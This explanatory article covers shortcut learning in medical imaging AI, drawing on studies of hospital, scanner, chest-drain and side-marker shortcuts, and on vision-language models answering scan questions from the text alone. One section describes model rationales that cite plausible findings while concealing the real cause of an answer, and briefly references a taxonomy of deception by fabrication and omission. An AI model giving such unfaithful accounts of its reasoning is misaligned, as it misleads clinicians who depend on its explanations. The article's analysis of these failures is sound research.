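# Spurious correlations in diagnostic AI and how a model's stated rationale can mask them

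## What is a diagnostic shortcut, and when does an explanation hide it?

Diagnostic AI systems take in medical data, such as an X-ray or a written case history, and return a diagnosis or a probability of disease. They learn to do this from past cases. Besides signs of disease, a chest X-ray from a past case can carry traces of the machine that made it, the patient's ward and any treatment the patient had already received. A *shortcut* is a feature the model uses that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. A model that relies on one can be right very often until it is used on patients in whom the feature and the disease no longer occur together.

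Image classifiers return a score for each disease. Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text, so they can also give reasons. An explanation of either system's output may point to sound clinical findings even when a shortcut produced that output.

### How training rewards a shortcut

To build an image classifier, engineers collect X-rays and label each one, say "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". For each X-ray, a neural network outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of disease. A formula called the loss gives a penalty that grows with the gap between that number and the label. The training software then makes small changes to the network's weights, often millions of them, to lower the average penalty, and repeats this until the penalty stops falling.

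The training procedure does not define pneumonia. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that the average loss has no term for whether a feature is legitimate. If an irrelevant feature correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the disease, training favours it. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), noise also matters, because an irrelevant feature that is clear may predict the label better in the available data than real signs that are faint and variable. Foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images, do not remove the problem. Kina and Petersen argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) that if a network can read a non-disease feature from the image and the feature correlates with the label, nothing discourages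 the network from using it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates shortcut learning with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by shape would also have worked, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules fit the training images, and testing on more images from the same source could not have shown which one the network had learned.

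### The portable-scanner example

Suppose a hospital supplies 2,000 chest X-rays. Half come from a ward where staff wheel a portable scanner to the bedside, and 80% of those patients have pneumonia. The other half come from an outpatient clinic with a fixed scanner, where 20% do. The portable scanner prints PORTABLE in the corner of every X-ray it takes. Suppose also that a model has learned only the rule "portable means pneumonia" and uses no information from the lungs.

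| Films | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Output of the rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 portable, ward | 800 | 200 | pneumonia | 800 |
| 1,000 fixed, clinic | 200 | 800 | no pneumonia | 800 |

The rule gets 1,600 of 2,000 films right, an accuracy of 80%. Researchers more often report the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the sick patient has a portable film and the healthy one has a clinic film, so the rule ranks them correctly. With probability 0.32, both films come from the same kind of scanner and the scores tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

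Training would find this rule because it lowers the loss. A common choice of loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A network that always outputs 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 per film. One that uses only the printed word, and outputs 0.8 for portable films and 0.2 for the rest, has an average loss of 0.50, so recognising one word in a corner reduces the loss by more than a quarter.

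At a second hospital, staff assign the scanner by tossing a coin. Of 1,000 patients with pneumonia and 1,000 without, 500 in each group get a portable film. The rule is now right for 1,000 of 2,000 patients, or 50%. Given a random pair of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly a quarter of the time and ties them half the time. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The loss rises to 0.92, which is worse than the ignorant network's.

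The second hospital provides an *external test*, meaning a test on patients from a hospital or source that supplied no training data. If the engineers had held back some of the original films for testing instead, they would have measured about 80% again. An external test can still miss the shortcut, because the next hospital may also take its portable scanner to its sickest patients. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns of this in real films. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had already suggested the portable scanner as a possible example, and noted that such a model might generalise well and still be of little clinical use. The doctor who ordered the bedside film would already know that the patient was too ill to travel, so the model's prediction would add little.

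In the example, the ward is a *confounder*, a factor linked to both the image and the diagnosis. The printed word is an *artefact*, a mark left by equipment, handling or treatment rather than by the disease. The statistical link between the word and the label is a *spurious correlation*, which fails when the setting changes. Many machine-learning papers call the shortcut feature itself a confounder, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* advises against this.

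A model can use a shortcut and still look at the lungs. Suppose the network also recognises an opacity, a pale patch in the lung, that is four times as common with pneumonia as without it, whichever scanner took the film. On the ward, the odds of pneumonia start at 4 to 1, and the opacity raises them to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. In the clinic, they start at 1 to 4, and the same opacity raises them to 1 to 1, or 50%. At the coin-tossing hospital, where half the patients are sick, the right figure is 80% on either machine, so the network's estimate is too high for portable films and too low for the others. Kina and Petersen's general description of shortcut learning is that ordinary training fits each group's scores to the share of sick patients that the group had in the training data.

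### How shortcuts get into medical data

Equipment is the most visible source of shortcuts. Hospitals differ in scanner brands, printed text, image processing and file compression, and if they also differ in the share of patients who are sick, each of these differences predicts disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the acquisition site, the scanner manufacturer, left and right markers on X-rays and surgical ink on skin, and adds that networks can exploit cues that people do not see at all. Such differences can also occur within one hospital. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% from the emergency department, and a network that Zech and colleagues trained could tell the two departments apart without error.

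Shortcuts can also arise from who gets scanned and when. According to *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database*, portable X-rays were expected to be more common among infected patients because British hospitals could take the machines to dedicated wards. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes a subtler case, in which regions refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease. The disease then looks different from region to region, and a model learns each region's scanner artefacts along with the signs of disease. Researchers can also create shortcuts by taking images of sick patients from one archive and images of healthy patients from another.

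Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped around a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. In Kina and Petersen's benchmark, a network had an AUC of 0.995 on X-rays where the drain's presence or absence matched the diagnosis. Where they conflicted, its AUC was 0.23, meaning that it usually rated a patient without a pneumothorax as more likely to have one than a patient who did. Such a model is most likely to miss a new, untreated pneumothorax.

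Labels are a less obvious source of shortcuts. Few datasets have a doctor label every image afresh; software usually extracts the labels from old radiology reports. For the Mount Sinai films, Zech and colleagues counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospital systems used. When standards differ in this way, anything that identifies the hospital helps to predict the label, even if the patients are equally sick. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of labelling software that is more accurate on reports in some languages than in others.

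Models that read text can use additional shortcuts. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists the style of reports, diseases that tend to occur together, and the data stored with an image as possible shortcuts. The wording of a question can also suggest its answer, so the model hardly needs the image. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), a study of Italian clinical questions, models sometimes gave the same answer to a question after the experimenters swapped the image.

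### Why "spurious" is a judgement

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but it can still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use the tides as an example. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Moving the sea would not light up the sky, so the correlation between them is spurious in the strict sense, yet it is stable, and someone could predict the tides from moonlight fairly well.

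A feature can be causally linked to a disease and still be a shortcut. A doctor inserts a chest drain because the patient has a pneumothorax, but a model that relies on the drain to detect the pneumothorax fails before the drain is inserted. Accounting for confounders is therefore not enough to rule out shortcuts.

Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The others judged correlations against goals for the model. About 44% called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data, 36% because it was irrelevant to the task, 28% because it did harm, and 18% because a person would not use it. Some papers used more than one of these criteria. A correlation can be spurious by one criterion and not by another. If every hospital uses portable scanners for its sickest patients, the link between portable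 scans and pneumonia will hold on new data but still be irrelevant to reading a lung. The same link is relevant to a manager forecasting how many hospital patients will need antibiotics.

Observed data alone cannot show whether a correlation is a shortcut. Jones and colleagues compare two cases whose causal structures could not be distinguished from such data. A network that predicts outcomes from brain scans can estimate the patient's age from the image, and it should use age because age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. In a collection of skin images, race may correlate with biopsy results only because some groups had poorer access to a clinic. Their rough test is to imagine the setting in which the model ought to work and ask whether the correlation would still exist there. Jones and Glocker add that withholding information from a model can only reduce its accuracy, unless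 that information will stop being predictive when the model is in use. Someone who knows the hospital has to predict whether that will happen, and may be wrong.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A *heat map*, or saliency map, scores each region of an image by its estimated influence on the output and usually shows the scores as colours over the image. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that software computes it after the prediction. A *rationale* is the written reasons a model gives for its answer. If the model writes the rationale step by step before answering, it is called a *chain of thought*.

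Suppose the portable-scanner model can also explain its answers. Given a chest X-ray taken on a ward, it answers "pneumonia" and adds "opacity in the right lower lobe". A radiologist would find this reasonable, because pneumonia often looks like that. An experimenter then erases only the word PORTABLE from the corner of the image, and the answer changes to "no pneumonia". When the experimenter restores the word and paints out the opacity, the answer is "pneumonia" again. These changes are called *counterfactual edits*, and together they show that the model's answer depended on the scanner marker rather than the opacity.

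The rationale is *plausible*, meaning that it convinces a reader, but not *faithful*, because it does not describe what actually produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two properties and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when people act on it. They also argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because a reader who already understood the model would not need one. Agreement with a radiologist's own notes therefore measures plausibility. The distinction also applies to heat maps, which they treat as claims about which parts of the input mattered that can be checked by erasing those parts. In the example, a faithful heat map would highlight the corner of the film.

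A model's explanation can misstate how it reached a diagnosis even when the diagnosis is correct. Most patients on the ward do have pneumonia, and many of their films will show an opacity, so an explanation that cites an opacity will often describe the patient accurately even though the model did not base its diagnosis on it.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure faithfulness in models that answer written questions. For each concept in a question, they estimate how much the distribution of answers shifts when only that concept changes, and how often the model's explanations present the concept as influential. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two measures. If the scanner marker and the opacity were the only concepts, the marker would have a large effect but never be presented as influential, the opacity would have no effect but often be presented as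 influential, and the correlation would be −1, the lowest possible value. Few cases are this clear, and Jacovi and Goldberg, who regard complete faithfulness as probably unattainable, prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is. Any answer is indirect because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers cannot observe the decision process itself, and their tests can lead to different conclusions.

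### Three ways of hiding a shortcut

An explanation can hide a shortcut by inventing a finding, by citing a real finding that did not determine the answer, or by leaving the shortcut out. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, similarly distinguishes between fabrication, omission, and arguments that stress some true considerations and downplay others.

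An invented finding is the easiest to catch. If a model describes an opacity in the right lower lobe and the lobe is clear, anyone who looks at the film can see the mistake. Several models in the Italian study described abnormalities in a heart tracing even when the image was a blank placeholder.

If the opacity a model cites is really there, looking at the film will seem to confirm the rationale, even if the model didn't use the opacity. The error shows when someone removes the opacity and the answer stays the same. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran this kind of check on written exam questions. They deleted, one at a time, the clinical concepts that six language models had cited, and only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. That figure probably understates how much the models used what they cited, because when two findings each suffice for a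 diagnosis, deleting either one doesn't change the answer, even if the model relied on both.

A rationale can omit the shortcut even if everything it states is true. Suppose the network gives the opacity some weight, as in the calculation with the odds, and the printed word pushes a borderline film over the threshold for a positive diagnosis. The opacity is real and did contribute, but the rationale doesn't mention the scanner, so a reader will assume the scanner played no part. Checking the findings the rationale names will not reveal the problem. Someone has to suspect the word in the corner and test the film with it erased.

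## Which shortcuts have medical image classifiers been caught using?

The portable-scanner model is hypothetical, but researchers have caught real classifiers relying on the hospital, the scanner, a chest drain or a letter in the corner of the film. Some of these misleading correlations were already in data that people were using to build diagnostic models. Researchers created the others by choosing which images to train on, and those experiments show what a network can exploit but not how often this happens in practice. Many of the accuracy figures date from 2018 to 2021 and are a poor guide to how well current models read an X-ray.

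### Pneumonia and the hospital

In 2018, Zech and colleagues tested whether a network trained at one hospital would work at another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The classifier was a DenseNet-121, a standard design at the time, already trained to classify everyday photographs.

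After training on films from both the NIH and Mount Sinai, the network had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two hospitals combined and 0.815 on films from Indiana. It did worse on each training hospital's films alone than on the combined set, with an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

This can happen because the AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In the combined data, more than nine in ten pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others came from the NIH. In most pairs, therefore, the two patients came from different hospitals, and knowing the hospital was enough to rank them. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked each film by its hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861.

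Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from a film, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. Its heat maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but covering the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH films into a grid of 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. The squares are not fully independent, because the network uses the surrounding image when it scores each one, but the traces of the hospital clearly extended well beyond the token.

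The researchers then varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital changed.

| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
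| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely the hospital was tied to the diagnosis, the better the network scored on films from the hospitals it was trained on. In Indiana, it scored highest when the hospital and the diagnosis were unrelated. The scores from the training hospitals are strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, since only the split of cases between hospitals had changed. The Indiana scores are less certain, because only 39 of the films there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. Networks trained on films from the NIH alone or Mount Sinai alone, however, did about as well in Indiana as on their own hospital's films.

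### Hip fractures and the course of care

A network can also pick up traces of how a single health system treats its patients. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They used a pretrained network to turn each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, then trained models on these to predict 20 variables: whether there was a fracture, five patient traits, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 details of how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner and the day of the week.

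All 20 variables could be predicted from the image to some degree. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, about the same as the 0.78 for the fracture itself. Variables describing how the hospital handled the case predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without the image, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

Badgeley and colleagues used matching to test whether the fracture model depended on these other variables. They kept the 207 test films with fractures and selected a similar number without fractures, choosing patients who resembled the fracture patients more and more closely.

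| How they chose the films without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all patient traits | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient traits and hospital handling | 0.52 |

In the last comparison, the scanner and the urgency of the order no longer separated the two groups, and the model performed close to chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). All of these films came from the original test set, so the researchers exposed the problem without needing a second hospital. The method does require good records, because films can be matched only on recorded variables.

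Such a model could mislead a doctor even if its scores are accurate on average. A doctor who knows the patient fell and the request was urgent will already suspect a fracture. If the model's score is high for the same reasons, the doctor may take it as independent confirmation and count the same facts twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the other variables as though they were unrelated. The AUC was 0.90, against 0.91 for a model that learned from everything jointly. The loss is small, but the AUC measures only how well patients are ranked, and double counting would mainly make the probabilities too extreme.

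In a counterexample from the same paper, Badgeley and colleagues matched test patients in the same way for another hip-fracture model, built by William Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but a model can evidently learn to recognize fractures from ordinary care data.

### Chest drains and surgical ink

Some shortcuts are signs of treatment, which appear in an image because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. In 2018, Zech and colleagues pointed out that chest drains, which are used to treat pneumothorax, often appear in the NIH's pneumothorax films. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) measured a classifier's performance on films without a drain. Hidden stratification means that a good average score conceals poor results in a subgroup.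 Most of the pneumothorax films in the study showed a drain, and the classifier performed far worse on those without one than its overall score suggested. A missed diagnosis was most dangerous for the patients without drains, because nobody had treated them yet.

The gap alone does not prove that the classifier was using drains. An untreated pneumothorax may be smaller and fainter, and the study lists subtle visual signs as another cause of hidden stratification. Faintness does not as easily explain the result on Kina and Petersen's drain benchmark, because a network that only missed faint cases would have scored around 0.5 rather than 0.23.

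Treated patients still complicate research on this dataset. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the NIH collection but repeated its main result on a second set of X-rays, in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax. It did so partly because some of the NIH's positive films were taken after treatment. In pathology, where models read microscope slides, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* warns that performance can differ by more than 20% between subgroups and advises testing each separately, including images from different scanners.

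Surgeons often draw around a suspicious lesion before cutting it out, so a classifier trained on skin photographs may learn to associate ink with cancer. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier classifier that distinguished harmless moles from melanomas. That classifier rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when the skin beside them was marked, and its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, fell significantly. A ruler in the photograph could have the same effect if doctors mainly measure the lesions that worry them.

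The melanoma study kept photographs with ink in its own data on the grounds that every lesion needed surgery and none was benign, so ink could not separate cancers from harmless moles. The study acknowledged that doctors might still outline thick, suspicious-looking melanomas more often than thin ones. Ink could then give away the answer, because the network was meant to tell invasive melanomas from those confined to the skin's surface layer.

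### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington examined how such networks worked in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, first released in October 2020. Few X-rays of infected patients existed, and developers had typically taken them from one source and X-rays of uninfected people from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

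The researchers call this worst-case confounding. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the university's computer science department, that techniques for weakening a misleading association fail when the association is perfect. The data contain no infected patients from the negative source and no uninfected patients from the positive source, so no example can help a model distinguish the disease from the source.

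#### The two datasets

Developers had usually published instructions for building their models rather than the trained models. Because training involves chance, the same instructions can produce different networks. As DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, this made the developers' models hard to recreate. The team therefore started from a representative design, again a DenseNet-121, and made and audited hundreds of variants.

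They built their first dataset in the usual way. The negatives were the same 112,120 NIH films that Zech and colleagues had used, all from 2015 or earlier. The positives came from a public repository of 408 films gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers.

The second dataset was supposed to be fairer. It combined 96,270 films from one hospital in Valencia, Spain, with 1,596 films of infected patients from several hospitals in the same region. The same research team published both collections, but they still differed in which hospitals took the films and when.

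#### Scores at home and away

The team trained networks on each dataset and tested them on new films from both. With one training set, the AUC was 0.992 on films from the same dataset and 0.76 on films from the other. With the other training set, it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The Allen School describes the networks' accuracy as having halved, which is easy to misread because the AUC itself did not halve. The drop from 0.992 to 0.76 is a loss of about half the network's advantage over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

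DeGrave and colleagues expected X-rays from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts than their other dataset, but networks trained on the single-region X-rays lost at least as much performance when tested on images from elsewhere.

The team checked several other possible causes for a fall of this size. Overly complex networks might be more prone to shortcuts, but an older, smaller network and a simple statistical model showed the same gap. The label might also have meant different things in different datasets. Scientific papers tend to print films with obvious signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive in people with clear lungs. But the gap remained after the researchers relabelled the Spanish films, counting as positive only those on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

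#### What the networks were using

The team first made heat maps to find the shortcuts. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares a film with a set of reference films, in this case from uninfected patients. It gradually changes each reference film into the film under study and tracks how strongly the network's output responds to each pixel along the way. Pixels that differ from the reference and affect the output receive high scores.

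Some heat maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted arrows added to the films for publication and the letters marking the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between sources. On one COVID-19-positive film, the bottom corners were highlighted most strongly, and on another, only the diaphragm was highlighted. Apart from the lungs, radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these areas.

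The researchers then trained two generator networks to redraw the films, one to turn negative films into convincing positives and the other to do the reverse. To discourage unnecessary changes, they penalized the generators when converting a film and then converting it back failed to recover the original. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the film's edges. The classifiers usually switched their answer when given the redrawn films.

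That result shows that the generators had changed something the classifiers relied on. Because the lungs, the letters and the edges had all changed together, the team edited one feature at a time by hand to find out which change mattered.

They took a positive and a negative film and swapped only the side markers in the corners. The negative film's output rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log-odds, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one in two. The positive film's output fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%, so the network also relied on other features.

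As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative film's output by more than the marker had, and none lowered the positive film's by as much. In another edit, they moved the shoulders in an uninfected patient's film to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive source. This multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by several hundred. These figures are for individual films, not averages, but they are direct evidence that changing a medically irrelevant feature changed the output.

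#### Why the external test was still too generous

DeGrave and colleagues argue that even the external AUC of 0.70 or 0.76 overstates the networks' ability to recognise the disease, because some shortcuts exist in both datasets. For example, both contain differences in how patients were positioned, and the shoulder experiment had shown that the networks responded to positioning.

The team also trained networks to identify the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. These networks had AUCs of at least 0.949 both on films from the same source as their training data and on external films. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the external test. The experiment shows that networks can detect these features in both datasets, but it did not measure how much the COVID-19 classifiers used them.

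Half of the performance disappeared, and shared shortcuts may explain some of the rest, so the researchers conclude that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the performance. The exact share is unknown.

DeGrave thought doctors were unlikely to have relied on these models, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had one of the published systems, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

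### Knee X-rays that "predicted" beer drinking

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks on a task that ought to fail, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks were surprisingly accurate. Diet leaves no mark on a knee that a doctor would recognise, so the networks must have been using something else that correlated with diet.

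The researchers point to differences in X-ray equipment and to markers of the clinic that took the X-ray. If patients at different clinics eat differently, a network that recognises the clinic can guess their diet. Patient characteristics could also contribute. A network may be able to identify a patient's sex from the bones, and men and women may drink different amounts of beer.

Attempts to remove the shortcuts helped only slightly. Hill reported that when the team prevented a network from learning one unwanted feature, it learned another it had previously ignored. The networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Zech and colleagues' grid of squares suggests an explanation. If the hospital leaves traces across most of the image, a network can still use the others when the most obvious one is covered, and training still rewards it for doing so.

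The study shows that a network's good performance does not prove that the image contains a medical signal. This matters most for researchers who claim to have found a disease in images where doctors see nothing. The study is weaker evidence of how models diagnose real diseases. Eating refried beans leaves no known sign on a knee, so the network had only shortcuts to learn from, whereas arthritis leaves signs that a network could also learn.

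### Traces of the machine

*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) tested how small a difference between scanners a network can use as a shortcut. It used breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients. Each scan has about 250 slices, and the network had to decide whether a slice contained a tumour. Some patients were scanned at a magnetic field strength of 1.5 tesla and others at 3 tesla.

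The researchers trained the networks on every slice with a tumour from the weaker scanners and every slice without one from the stronger scanners. Accuracy was 99% on other patients chosen in the same way, but on an unbiased test set it was 52% for one type of network and 55% for another. The networks were labelling slices from the weaker scanners as tumours and the rest as healthy. Ten repetitions with different patients gave the same pattern. When the researchers trained on randomly chosen patients instead, test accuracy was around 80%, so the networks could learn to detect tumours when the scanner type did not predict the label.

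Won and colleagues also linked the label perfectly to other features. Turning the tumour-free slices upside down caused another collapse in accuracy, from 100% to 52%. When they linked tumours to the patient's ethnicity, menopausal status or planned operation, test accuracy stayed between 69% and 77%. A perfect correlation was therefore not enough to make a network rely on a feature instead of the tumour, because the feature also had to be easier to detect.

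Scanners with different field strengths differ in design, but Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested whether networks could tell apart individual machines of the same model. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body. Tissue that absorbs the light gives off sound, which the machine turns into an image. Because blood absorbs light strongly, the image can show how well a limb is supplied with blood. The study used calf scans from 295 people, about half of whom had narrowed leg arteries. Each person had been scanned on one of two machines.

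One machine's images had streaks from broken sensors and a ring-shaped pattern of noise. In the other machine, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. The researchers corrected these faults, which considerably reduced the visible differences, but a network could still identify the machine perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. From a patch 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the image, it achieved an AUC of 0.98 when the patch included several wavelengths of light and 0.74 when it included one.

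The team then selected training patients so that the machine and the disease were correlated to different degrees. They measured the correlation with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no correlation and 1 or −1 when one variable determines the other. If half the patients are sick and each machine scans half of all patients, a phi of 0.5 or −0.5 means 75% of the patients on one machine are sick and 25% on the other.

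With a link of that strength, a network trained to detect the artery disease did well only on test data where the link was similar or stronger. It tended to call patients from one machine sick and those from the other healthy. At a phi of 1 or −1, its answers depended on the machine alone. Some bias already appeared at 0.25, where 62.5% of one machine's patients and 37.5% of the other's would be sick. A hospital study could easily end up with such a difference by accident, for instance if one clinic treats more serious cases.

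The bias disappeared when the machine and the disease were unrelated, even though the machine was still easy to identify. The risk was unusually high here because the disease was hard to detect, with an AUC of about 0.77, while the machine was trivial to identify. An earlier paper from the same group, *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025), found a shortcut based on the patient's sex in this type of image, but the machine left a stronger trace in the data than sex did.

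Only one of the two machines was a version certified for sale in Europe, which may account for some of the difference between them. The study therefore shows that networks can tell apart two machines sold under the same name, but it does not show whether they would do as well with two machines of exactly the same version.

### Which shortcuts could a radiologist see?

The cases differ in whether someone looking at the image could have spotted the shortcut, and in whether researchers found the correlation in existing data or created it.

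| Shortcut | Could a person see it? | Source of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Yes | Existing data |
| Ink on the skin | Yes | Existing practice |
| Side markers and arrows on COVID-19 films | Yes | Existing data |
| Position of the shoulders, brightness of the film's edges | Yes, but the pattern appears only across many films | Existing data |
| Upside-down MRI slices | Yes | Created by researchers |
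| Hospital, in pneumonia films | Partly: the metal token is visible, but most of the traces are not obvious | Existing data, then varied by researchers |
| Scanner and urgency of the order, in hip films | No visible sign identified | Existing data |
| Magnetic field strength | Apparently not | Created by researchers |
| Photoacoustic machine | Streaks and rings before correction, little afterwards | Created by researchers |

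The entry for magnetic field strength is based on sample images that Won and colleagues print side by side and describe as indistinguishable. They did not test whether radiologists could tell the images apart, and an MRI specialist might do better than chance.

Even an obvious visual shortcut can go unnoticed. Zech and colleagues did not know at first how their network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward films from its emergency films, because nobody had thought to compare the two sets. When they looked through the images by hand, they found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency films were stored with black and white reversed, so that air looked white, and had distinctive lettering.

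A radiologist reading one film at a time has more trouble spotting these shortcuts. A drain or a side marker is easy to see, but it raises no suspicion because it belongs on the film. Shoulders that sit slightly too high are noticeable only when someone compares hundreds of films. DeGrave and colleagues made such differences visible by averaging all the images in each collection, which made the markers and pale borders stand out.

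Some shortcuts cannot be seen by inspecting an image, and there may be nothing to erase. Unlike a printed word, the strength of a scanner's magnet affects every pixel of an MRI slice. Won and colleagues could expose that shortcut because they knew which scanner had produced each image and could test the network on patients for whom the scanner no longer predicted the correct answer.

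## How can a model answer questions about a scan without using the scan?

A vision-language model receives a question along with the scan, often with the patient's history and a list of possible answers, and this text may be enough to predict the correct answer. Its shortcut therefore doesn't have to be in the image, as it does with a classifier that receives only an image. The vision-language model can still write a rationale that describes an opacity or a mass as if it had found one in the scan.

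Some of the text in a question, such as the patient's age and symptoms, is sound medical evidence that a doctor would use too. It becomes a shortcut when the task is to interpret the scan, because a model can answer correctly without being able to read the scan. Other clues, such as an unusually long answer option, have nothing to do with the patient.

### What the words give away

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models in 13 configurations on 7,706 multiple-choice questions with images from six medical collections. They left out different parts of the input.

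| What the models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

A small language model that Wang and colleagues trained to guess the answer from the options alone scored 38% on questions it had not seen, and 58% on one of the six collections. Random guessing would score about 22%, so the options contain some information about the answer.

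A model can use the length of the options as a clue. The correct option is often the longest, probably because question writers add qualifications to make it strictly true. In 306 questions, the researchers lengthened one or two wrong options so that the correct one no longer stood out. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the other wrong options 2.9 points less often, which suggests that they favored longer options and that the edits had not simply made the questions harder. The effect varied a lot between models. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, lost 9.3 points, while GPT-5.4 lost 1.8, too little to distinguish from no change. But GPT-5.4 also wrote the edits, so its result may not be comparable.

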